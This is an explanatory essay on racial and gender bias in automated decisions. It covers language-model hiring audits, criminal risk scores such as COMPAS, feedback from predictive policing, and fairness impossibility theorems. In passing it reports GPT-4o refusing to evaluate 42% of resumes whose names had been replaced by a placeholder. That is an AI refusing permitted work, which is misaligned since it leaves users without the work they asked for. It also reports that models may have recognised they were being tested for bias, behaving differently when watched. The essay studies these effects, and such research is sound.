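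The models may have recognized that they were being tested. When the four applications were identical except for the names, the models always declared a tie, and when asked later what the request had been for, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. So the researchers also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. The models then described the request as a fairness test only 2% of the time, and they still showed no racial gap in hiring. With extra data, the researchers could rule out a hiring penalty as large as the biggest one in the charity study, but they could not do so for lending or triage. The hiring test used only 12 base resumes. The researchers also allowed ties, which the charity study had not, so a forced ranking might still produce the reversal.

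**The order of the candidates.** In the same study, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic difference did, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Older models show a much larger order effect. In *Fragile preferences*, a study of order effects, GPT-4o-mini chose between a man and a woman and picked the woman 54.8% of the time, but it picked the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time. An auditor who always lists the woman first could easily mistake such an effect for gender bias.

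In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), who both work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, varied the wording of the job advertisement. They asked six small models to rate how well a job suited a candidate on a ten-point scale, and explicitly stated the candidate's gender or race. When the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", women averaged 6.72 and men 6.85. When it used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", women averaged 7.53 and men 7.11. The wording therefore changed which gender scored higher on average, although the researchers tested the change in women's scores and not the gap between women and men.

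To study race, Kitahara and Yamaguchi compared job advertisements that welcomed underrepresented candidates with ones that asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style. Black candidates' average score fell from 8.45 to 6.25, and white candidates' from 7.16 to 6.16. The researchers describe this as a penalty for non-white candidates, but white candidates had the lowest average with both wordings. Black candidates' lead over white candidates shrank from 1.29 points to 0.09.

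A name, a membership, a dialect or a plain statement can each signal a person's race, and a model may respond to them differently. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals of the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the models' answers. Both the size of the measured bias and the group it favoured depended on the signal. An audit that uses only names may therefore miss a bias that an applicant's membership of a Black engineers' society would trigger.

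**Preference training.** Researchers often explain the advantage for women and minorities as overcorrection. On this account, the model picks up prejudices from its source text during pretraining, and people who then reward fair-sounding answers push it past neutral. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, after finding that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. Gao and colleagues interpret their own results the same way. Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models partly fit this account, since they were trained for tasks such as search rather than to please human judges, and they preferred white names. However, that preference disappeared when the names were equally common.

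GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't fit the preference training explanation well, because it had also been through preference training but favoured white men in the audit by Gao and colleagues. The explanation works only if later preference training was different, but later models also differ in size and in the text they learned from. Running the same audit on one model before and after its preference training would test the explanation directly, but none of these teams did that. The wording of the job and the choice between rating and ranking have been tested directly, but preference training, probably the most common explanation, is still a guess.

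### Telling the model to be fair

Since the employer controls the prompt, the easiest remedy is to add an instruction. Hoffstedde and colleagues told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The advantage for women fell from 0.16 points to 0.14, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Gerszberg and colleagues tried adding a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion and, separately, asking the models for reasons. Neither reduced bias consistently, and asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. Karvonen and Marks also found that simple anti-bias instructions failed in prompts with realistic company details.

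Removing the name worked much better in the Japanese study, where it eliminated nearly the whole gap. That was almost inevitable, because the name was the only difference between the male and female versions. Real resumes have other signs of gender, and the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues suggests that words like "decisive" would still affect the result. GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the resumes after software had replaced the name with a placeholder.

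### Whether human reviewers correct the model

Many employers rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject anyone without human review.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for a job, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. Simulating the recommendations let the researchers set how strongly the system favoured white or non-white candidates.

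People who had no recommendations, or neutral ones, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, according to HR Dive. With a moderately biased system, their choices leaned towards whichever group it favoured, so prejudice they already held can't fully explain the result. With a severely biased system, they chose the candidates it favoured about 90% of the time, slightly less often than the system did.

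Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people cannot adequately identify and correct such bias, and that rules requiring a human in the loop do not solve the problem. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that including bias tests in recruiters' training may help. But Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, did not want to place all the responsibility on users, and also called for work by developers and new policy.

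The experiment used simulated advice, and a recruiter who has to work with the person hired might take more care. But real bias may be harder to spot than the bias in the experiment. Suppose a model calls back 50% of white applicants and 48% of equally qualified Black applicants, roughly the gap that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A reviewer who checks 100 Black applicants will see about 52 rejections, including about two applicants whom the model would have called back under a white name. Nothing in their files distinguishes those two from the other 50, and the reviewer never sees the same resume with a different name.

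## Sentencing risk scores and the use of arrests to measure crime

In criminal cases, models usually produce a risk score, an estimate of how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. Judges consult these scores when they set bail (the conditions on which an arrested person can go home before trial) and often again at sentencing. Prisons use them to decide where to hold people, parole boards to decide whom to release early, and probation officers to decide how closely to supervise someone.

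*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that 28 US states used risk scores at sentencing, as did some counties in at least seven more. A later list in their *Online Appendix* (2023) includes Alabama, Idaho, Illinois and Oregon. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a 2020 survey that found every state used such a tool somewhere in its criminal justice system.

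### A checklist with points

Most of these tools are far simpler than a language model. They add up points for the items on a checklist, like a resume screener that adds up a weight for each word. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist that Kentucky used for bail decisions from March 2011 to July 2013.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| No verified local address, or under a year in the area | 2 |
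| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a serious felony (Class A, B or C) | 1 |
| Another case already pending | 7 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or an earlier missed date in a felony or misdemeanour case | 2 |
| Earlier missed date for a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
| Misdemeanour conviction | 2 |
| Felony conviction | 1 |
| Violent crime conviction | 1 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
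| Conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A defendant with a pending case, a missed court date, a misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug abuse scored 13, so the judge saw "moderate". If the same defendant also could not show a means of support, the total rose to 14 and the judge saw "high".

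Race is not on the list, but several items depend on a person's income or past contact with the police. A misdemeanour conviction adds more points than a felony conviction.

### How COMPAS works

COMPAS is harder to inspect because its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula private. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court nevertheless let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing.

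The full assessment has 137 items, which cover the defendant's criminal record, friends, housing, money, drug use and attitudes. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of them identify needs that a probation officer might address, such as addiction treatment, and are not used to calculate the risk score. Northpointe says that race is not among the items, according to *How to (partially) evaluate automated decision systems* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2018).

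Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes two main risk scales, one for any new offence and one for violence. On each scale, the software ranks the defendant against a comparison group of other offenders and gives a score from 1 to 10. Typically, 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. A score of 8 means that about 70% of the comparison group ranked lower, but it is easy to misread as an 80% chance of reoffending. Each agency chooses its own comparison group, such as people in prison, in jail or on probation, so the same defendant could score 6 in one county and 4 in another.

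DCJS, New York State's criminal justice agency, studied 16,303 people who began probation outside New York City in 2009 and found that those with higher risk scores were more likely to be rearrested. The rearrest rate rose with each step in the score, from 9.1% at a score of 1 to 64.1% at a score of 10.

### Rearrest as a label

Judges want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but nobody has a complete record of who commits crimes, so developers rely on police and court records. Virginia trained its risk score for nonviolent offenders on new felony convictions within three years, and a separate score for sex offenders on rearrests within five years. According to ProPublica, the news organisation whose 2016 analysis made COMPAS controversial, that tool's developers used new charges within two years as their benchmark.

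The choice of label greatly changes the measured rate of reoffending, even before race is considered. Among nonviolent offenders whom Virginia sentenced in the year to June 2001, 12–16% had a new felony conviction within three years, but 33–40% had a new felony charge. Most of the charges that did not lead to a felony conviction ended in dismissal or in a plea to a misdemeanour.

The more serious problem is that the label combines what people do with what the police do:

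$$P(\text{arrest}) = P(\text{offence}) \times P(\text{arrest} \mid \text{offence})$$

Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups commit an offence after release. Police patrol the first group's neighbourhoods more heavily, so 50% of its offences lead to an arrest, compared with 30% of the second group's. The recorded reoffending rates will be 15% and 9%. A model that accurately predicts each group's arrest rate will rate the first group 1.67 times as risky, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. If a court treats anyone with a score above 12% as high risk, it will flag everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

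No one can detect the mistake from the records alone, because they would look the same if police caught half of all offenders in both groups and the second group really did offend less, at a rate of 18%. Anyone who attributes a gap in rearrest rates to biased policing or to a difference in crime needs evidence from outside the police database.

Checking the score separately by race doesn't help either. In the example, 15% of the people with a 15% score are rearrested, and 9% of those with a 9% score, so the model passes. Validation studies of real tools use a similar check. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), whose work Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik summarise, studied the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which the federal system uses for people already convicted. Black and white offenders with the same score were equally likely to be rearrested. Black offenders had higher scores on average, which Skeem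 and Lowenkamp attributed to differences in criminal history. They did not regard criminal history as a proxy for race, because it helps explain why the groups' later arrest rates differ. This is a fair description of arrests, but it doesn't establish how much of the difference in arrest rates came from policing.

Uneven policing also affects the inputs. If two people have each committed four offences, the one from the first group will have two arrests on average and the other 1.2. A checklist that gives points for past arrests will score the first person higher, even if its developers obtained a perfect label.

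In Virginia, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than Black defendants for whom the state's guidelines recommended the same sentence. Stevenson and Doleac traced the gap in scores mainly to prior incarceration, employment, gender and marital status. Virginia dropped the socioeconomic items in 2013, but they found no evidence that this changed racial disparities in sentencing.

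The label has two other weaknesses. People in prison have little opportunity to reoffend, so developers learn mostly from people whom judges chose to release, or who left prison older and in different circumstances. A tool may also reflect the policing of one place. For example, developers built the pretrial scale in COMPAS from data on 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019).

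### How policing feeds back into its own records

Police also use such records to decide where to patrol. Los Angeles, Baltimore and other cities have adopted software for this purpose, according to *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026). The worry is that patrols produce arrests, which then attract more patrols.

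Suppose two districts each record ten crimes in a typical week. One week the first district records 11 by chance, so the software sends extra officers there, and they find 20% more crime than anyone would otherwise have noticed. The next week, the first district records 12 crimes and the second records ten. The software therefore keeps the extra officers in the first district, and the difference in recorded crime that began by chance persists.

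Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this idea with drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

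They then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. For each day of 2011, it picked the areas where it predicted the most drug crime. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were roughly equal.

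Finally, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to the next day's data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and the rest of the city grew over the year, compared with a run without them.

This was a simulation, and Oakland's police had turned down predictive policing, as Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not examine any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. PredPol has argued that its software can't violate civil rights in the way other systems might, because it doesn't use race. That doesn't answer the study, since the algorithm in the simulation didn't use race either.

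The health survey is weaker evidence, because national patterns of drug use may not hold in one city. But the feedback result doesn't depend on the survey, as HRDAG, the researchers' organisation, explains in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016). Even if the first day's records were perfectly representative, sending officers to some areas and counting what they found would make the later records unrepresentative. The result does depend on the 20% figure, which Lum and Isaac chose for the simulation rather than measured.

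An arrest that would not have happened in another part of town can raise a defendant's risk score for years. It also counts as reoffending in the data used to train the next model.

### Are arrests for violent crime more reliable?

Drug possession is close to the worst case for using arrests to measure crime, because police mostly find it by looking for it. A robbery victim can call the police wherever patrols are. Some researchers and developers therefore prefer to predict violent crime. If violent offences led to arrest 50% of the time in one group and 45% in the other, equal offending rates of 30% would appear as arrest rates of 15% and 13.5%, and the first group would look only 1.11 times as risky.

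The argument is plausible, but victims' reports are also biased. Lum and Isaac note that people's willingness to report crime depends on how much they trust the police. They add that nobody knows how this balances against the effect of patrols, and that the balance probably varies by type of crime. If residents of a heavily policed area stop reporting assaults, the records will understate violence there, the opposite of the error for drugs. Surveys of crime victims can produce national estimates of unreported crime, but they provide little information about individual cities, and a court would need an estimate for its own city.

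Predicting violence also doesn't change the model's inputs. Even with a reliable label, a model may use old drug convictions to predict violence, though it will give them less weight if they turn out to be weak predictors. And the argument doesn't cover many tools in use. Virginia's main risk score applied only to people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud, and predicted a new felony conviction of any kind.

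### Virginia: what judges did with the score

The harm a risk score does depends partly on whether judges follow it, and even a fair score can do harm if they follow it for some defendants and not others. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reviews interview studies and reports that court staff have mixed opinions of risk scores and differ in how much they use them. In a survey of Virginia judges, one likened using the score to consulting a psychic, and only half said they always or almost always considered it for nonviolent offenders.

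In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it set out to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, using a risk score to choose them. From July 2002, the cover sheet of a defendant's sentencing papers had a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which the official filling in the form ticked if the score was below a cutoff.

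Stevenson and Doleac first compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, who were alike in almost everything except the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the score influenced judges, although they followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases that had one.

The researchers then compared sentences before and after the change, and accounted for other trends by using defendants who were not eligible for the score. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not fall, apparently because judges treated a missing tick as a reason to be harsher, which cancelled out their leniency towards people who had one. The researchers also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

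One reason is that judges were reluctant to lock up young people. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, more than the 9 points for five or more previous spells in jail or prison. But judges diverted defendants under 23 more often than older ones with the same score and recommended sentence, by 6 to 7 percentage points. After the score was introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration still rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it would have risen by about 15 if judges had followed every recommendation. This leniency looks more like a deliberate choice than a prediction error, since courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy.

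The results by race are less certain. Across the state, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score widened the gap between Black and white defendants, though they could not rule out a 12% relative increase in Black defendants' sentences. Among the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the score, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants'. Part of this increase came from Black defendants' higher scores, and the rest came from judges more often being lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. These judges may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and the researchers call the finding a red flag, not a general estimate.

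In simulations where judges fully complied with the risk scores, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 3.7 percentage points relative to white defendants', but this result weakened when the simulation gave some low-risk defendants a short jail term instead of none. The journal version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

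In practice, Virginia moved in the other direction. Judges diverted 45–50% of low-risk defendants in the early years and only 35–40% later on.

### Kentucky: one recommendation, different results by race

Virginia's judges received the score and the recommendation together, so it is hard to tell which mattered. In Kentucky, judges setting bail already knew whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended that they let low- and moderate-risk defendants go home without paying bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The checklist stayed the same, so Albright could study the effect of the recommendation separately from the effect of the score.

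Just before the law, 90% of cases scored low or moderate, but judges waived money bail in only 32% of those. Afterwards, lenient decisions became about 50% more common for these defendants, with no similar change for the high-risk group. Some of this increase probably came from judges who began considering the risk levels only when the law required it. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other cases, the recommendation itself still increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cutoff.

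The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendants. Albright suggests that it let judges who followed it share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. Several Virginia judges described a similar motive to Stevenson and Doleac.

In an earlier version of the study, Albright (2024) divided about 142,000 cases by race. Before the law, judges had waived money bail for Black and white defendants at similar rates. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, and the difference remained when Albright compared defendants with identical scores.

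If judges had followed the checklist, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. About two-thirds of it came from how judges used the scores, which an audit of the checklist alone would have missed.

Most of the evidence suggests that the racial difference arose because judges in different counties responded differently to the recommendation, rather than because individual judges applied it more generously to white defendants. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Judges in counties with more Black defendants were less likely to change their decisions for defendants of any race. When Albright's analysis allowed for each judge responding differently to the law, the racial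 difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places felt that the recommendation gave them less political protection.

The law also helped fewer people because judges often didn't follow the recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimate that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed them, but it rose by only 4. Teaching each judge to treat Black and white defendants alike would probably have done little to narrow the racial gap, which would have shrunk more if the judges who had barely changed their decisions had been persuaded to follow the recommendations.

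## Why a risk score cannot equalise every error rate

In 2016 ProPublica and Northpointe examined the same COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and disagreed about whether the scores were fair to Black people. They used different measures of fairness, which generally conflict when base rates differ between groups.

### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica published its findings on 23 May 2016. According to its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, since the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release at that stage. They then matched these people to criminal records by name and birth date. In a random sample of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong.

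The error rates were calculated from 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. Any new arrest in that time counted as a rearrest, except for minor matters such as traffic tickets and missed court dates. A medium or high score (5 or above) counted as a prediction of rearrest.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 | 966 |
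| Medium or high score | 2,174 | 854 |
| Medium or high score, and a new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high score, but no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, but a new arrest | 532 | 461 |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 44.8%. The rate for white defendants was 23.5%. The false negative rate was lower for Black defendants, at 28.0%, than for white defendants, at 47.7%. ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar past and later records. Cynthia Rudin and colleagues have since challenged that result.

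Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique, arguing mainly that a given score meant about the same thing for both races. In ProPublica's own table, 63% of the Black defendants with medium or high scores had a new arrest, compared with 59% of the white defendants. Individual scores show the same pattern. In *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) found that 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with 60% of white defendants with the same score. A judge therefore doesn't need to know a defendant's race to interpret a 7.

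Northpointe also objected to counting medium scores as predictions of rearrest. ProPublica answered that if only high scores counted, Black defendants with no new arrest were three times as likely as white ones to be wrongly flagged, instead of about twice as likely.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* wrongly argues that a white defendant with a medium or high score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. It relies on the likelihood ratio, which compares how common such scores are among people with and without a new arrest. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, so a medium or high score raised the odds of rearrest more for white defendants. But Black defendants had a higher rearrest rate overall, and among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants were rearrested, compared with 59% of white defendants.

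*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many people with new arrests in its two-year sample, which raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and positive predictive values in the table are therefore too high, but the mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

The two sides' main figures can both be right because they have different denominators. ProPublica divided the 805 wrongly flagged Black defendants by the 1,795 who had no new arrest. Northpointe's measure divides the same 805 by the 2,174 who had a medium or high score.

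### Chouldechova's identity

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that the two results are connected by a simple formula. Take a group of $n$ people with base rate $p$. Of these, $pn$ have the outcome, and the model correctly flags $pn(1-\text{FNR})$ of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. The positive predictive value (PPV) determines how many false flags come with the correct ones. If it is 60%, there are two false flags for every three correct ones, and in general there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false flags for each correct one. Dividing the number of false flags by the $(1-p)n$ people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

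$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

Suppose a model has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,200 people, but the groups' base rates are 50% and 40%.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 600 | 480 |
| Correct flags (65% of them) | 390 | 312 |
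| False flags (two for every three correct ones) | 260 | 208 |
| People without the outcome | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 43.3% | 28.9% |

Suppose a risk score has the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate in two groups, but the outcome it predicts is more common in the first. The score then correctly flags a larger share of the first group. Because the same proportion of flags is wrong in both groups, it also wrongly flags a larger share of the first group. That group has proportionally fewer people without the outcome, so its false positive rate is higher. This follows from the difference in base rates alone. When base rates differ, the two groups therefore cannot match on all three measures unless the score never gives a false alarm.

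A developer can still choose which measure will differ. Suppose COMPAS had to have the same positive predictive value for both races and lower Black defendants' false positive rate to that of white defendants. Chouldechova calculated that it would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, instead of 28%.

The alternative is to let the positive predictive values differ. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, Chouldechova reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often for both races. The positive predictive value stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. Broward County told ProPublica that it had not changed how it used the scores.

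Chouldechova also showed how a risk score's errors can lengthen sentences. Suppose a court adds a year to the sentence of everyone with a medium or high score. At the error rates ProPublica found, Black defendants who would not have been arrested again would serve an extra 5.4 months on average, and white defendants an extra 2.8 months.

### The theorem for scores

Judges see a score instead of a simple flag, so one might hope to avoid the problem by dropping the threshold. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that this doesn't work. They considered scores that are meant as probabilities, and three conditions:

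- The score is calibrated within each group, so that among people who score 0.7, for example, 70% have the outcome in either group.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof is short. If ten people in a group score 0.7, their scores add up to 7, and calibration means that seven of them have the outcome. Adding up all the scores in the group therefore gives the number of people with the outcome, so the average score is the base rate $p$. Let $x$ be the average score of people without the outcome and $y$ the average score of people with it. Then

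$$(1-p)x + py = p, \quad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y)$$

Suppose a risk score is calibrated, so that each group's average score equals its base rate, the share of its members who have the predicted outcome. If people with the outcome have an average score of 0.6 in both groups, people without it average 0.4 in a group with a base rate of 50% and 0.27 in a group with a base rate of 40%. Both averages can be the same across the groups only if the base rates are equal or people with the outcome average 1. In the second case, people without the outcome average 0, and the score has identified everyone correctly.

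The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to a judge's own estimates of risk. It holds whether or not race is an input.

Equal base rates make it possible to meet the conditions but don't guarantee it. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of two groups with the same average risk, one with more people at high risk. A single threshold flags more of that group and gives it a higher false positive rate.

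Nor does it help much to settle for nearly equal measures. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can come close to all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out how much unfairness has to remain if a score is calibrated for the population as a whole:

$$\text{miscalibration} + \text{imbalance} = \text{MSE} \times (s_1 - s_0)$$

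The left side is a weighted sum of the between-group differences that violate the three conditions. MSE is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome. $s_1$ is one group's share of the people with the outcome, and $s_0$ is the same group's share of the people without it. In ProPublica's table, Black defendants make up 66% of those with a new arrest and 55% of those without, so $s_1 - s_0$ is about 0.12.

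A repair that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only exchange one kind of unfairness for another. Total unfairness rises when the score becomes less accurate and falls when it becomes more accurate. When Elzayn and Goldin tried published fairness methods on the COMPAS data, reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and the total grew. However, disparities in opposite directions cancel out in the total, so a small total can hide two large disparities.

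### Which measure should give way?

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued in 2016 that it is hard to call a rule equitable if a risk score of 7 means something different for Black and white defendants. A judge who knew of the difference would have a reason to take race into account. Long goes further in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), arguing that equal false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness.

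One reason to distrust the false positive rate is that it depends on who else is in the group. Suppose police in Broward had arrested another 500 Black people on trivial charges, and all 500 got low scores and were not arrested again. Black defendants' false positive rate would have fallen from 44.8% to 35.1% without helping any of the 805 people wrongly flagged as high risk.

A discriminatory score can still pass a test of calibration. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and a court jails anyone whose risk is above 30%. The score sorts Black defendants by their records into groups with a 10%, 20% or 40% risk, but assigns every white defendant a 20% risk regardless of record. It is calibrated for both races, yet the court jails only Black defendants. A developer with worse data about one group could produce a similar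 score by accident.

COMPAS also failed the calibration test by sex. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe had a separate version for women, but Broward didn't use it. This is a problem for anyone who defends COMPAS because its scores meant the same for both races. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that people don't usually consider a lack of calibration unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and doubts that algorithms should be judged differently.

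The computer scientist Nathan Srebro, who helped develop an approach that equalises error rates across groups, told ProPublica that without it one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. The case for equalising error rates is strongest for detention, where a false positive can put someone in jail.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues more cautiously that if the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, that isn't unfair in itself but is a good reason to suspect unfairness. In Broward, COMPAS produced about 1.5 false positives for each false negative among Black defendants, and about 0.76 among white defendants.

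Equalising the rates can mean jailing lower-risk defendants and releasing higher-risk ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effect in 2017 with their own model of violent rearrest, built from Broward data. They assumed that the county would jail 30% of defendants. With one threshold for everyone, it would have jailed 32% of the Black defendants who had no violent rearrest and 14% of the white defendants who had none. With equal false positive rates, 14% of the people in jail would have been lower-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released, and violent crime by released defendants would have risen by an estimated 7%.

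A more basic objection is that the best way to equalise the rates uses a different threshold for each race, so two defendants with the same risk could get different decisions because of their race. A court could also equalise the false positive rates of Black and white defendants by flagging another 318 white defendants who had no new arrest, which would treat those defendants worse without helping anyone.

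Supporters of equal error rates can reply that the requirement gives developers a reason to collect better data about the group with more errors, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) acknowledges. If more informative data exist, collecting them would be a better fix than moving the thresholds.

ProPublica's base rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, are rates of rearrest, which can differ from rates of reoffending. If police catch a larger share of Black reoffenders than white ones, a Black defendant and a white defendant who both score 7 may pose different risks. Northpointe's defence, that a given score means the same risk for both groups, would then fail.

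ProPublica's figures could also be wrong, because some of its "false positives" may have reoffended without being caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures from 2015 showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Nobody knows the true reoffending rates for Broward, so on this view a court has good reason to doubt both sets of figures but no corrected score to use instead. The theorem would still apply to the true rates unless they were equal across groups.

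Base rates may also change in response to the system itself. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who change their behaviour according to how an algorithm will classify them. In this model, groups can have both equal error rates and equal predictive values, but only if they face different rewards or penalties for the same classification. This is little improvement for anyone who objects to setting separate thresholds for each group.

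*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends equal false positive rates for detention, equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and calibration for a risk score that a doctor interprets. Choosing the measure by its use is probably the most workable answer, but one COMPAS score may inform decisions about bail, sentencing and supervision. A high score might lead to jail in one case and drug treatment in another.

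A court can also reduce the harm of an error without changing the score. In the earlier example, lengthening sentences by a month instead of a year would shrink the average racial gap among people with no new arrest from 2.6 months to about six days. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggested in 2016 that courts consider replacing money bail with something like electronic monitoring.

Narayanan (2025) thinks in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the whole debate is misplaced, because an algorithm's statistics are a poor guide to what happens to people. Bail decisions in Kentucky support this view, since about two-thirds of the racial gap in them came from how judges used the scores. But the other third came from the scores themselves, so the choice of measure still matters.

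### Disparities with no faulty input

Much of the gap between the false positive rates for Black defendants (44.8%) and white defendants (23.5%) may come from the difference in their base rates rather than from any particular input to the score. Putting white defendants' base rate into Chouldechova's identity, while keeping Black defendants' other figures, lowers the Black false positive rate to 27.5%, which removes 17 of the 21 points. Putting Black defendants' base rate into the white calculation adds 15 points to the white rate. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that the gap would have been large even if the score's inputs had predicted rearrest equally well for both races.

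That doesn't make the gap in error rates acceptable. If policing caused part of the difference in base rates, the evidence would be in how police make arrests. A feature attribution for COMPAS wouldn't reveal that evidence, though it might show that a defendant's score came mostly from age and past arrests, both of which predict rearrest.

Removing every input connected with race isn't a solution either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that when base rates differ between groups, inputs cannot predict the outcome at all if they carry no information about group membership, either overall or among people with the same outcome.

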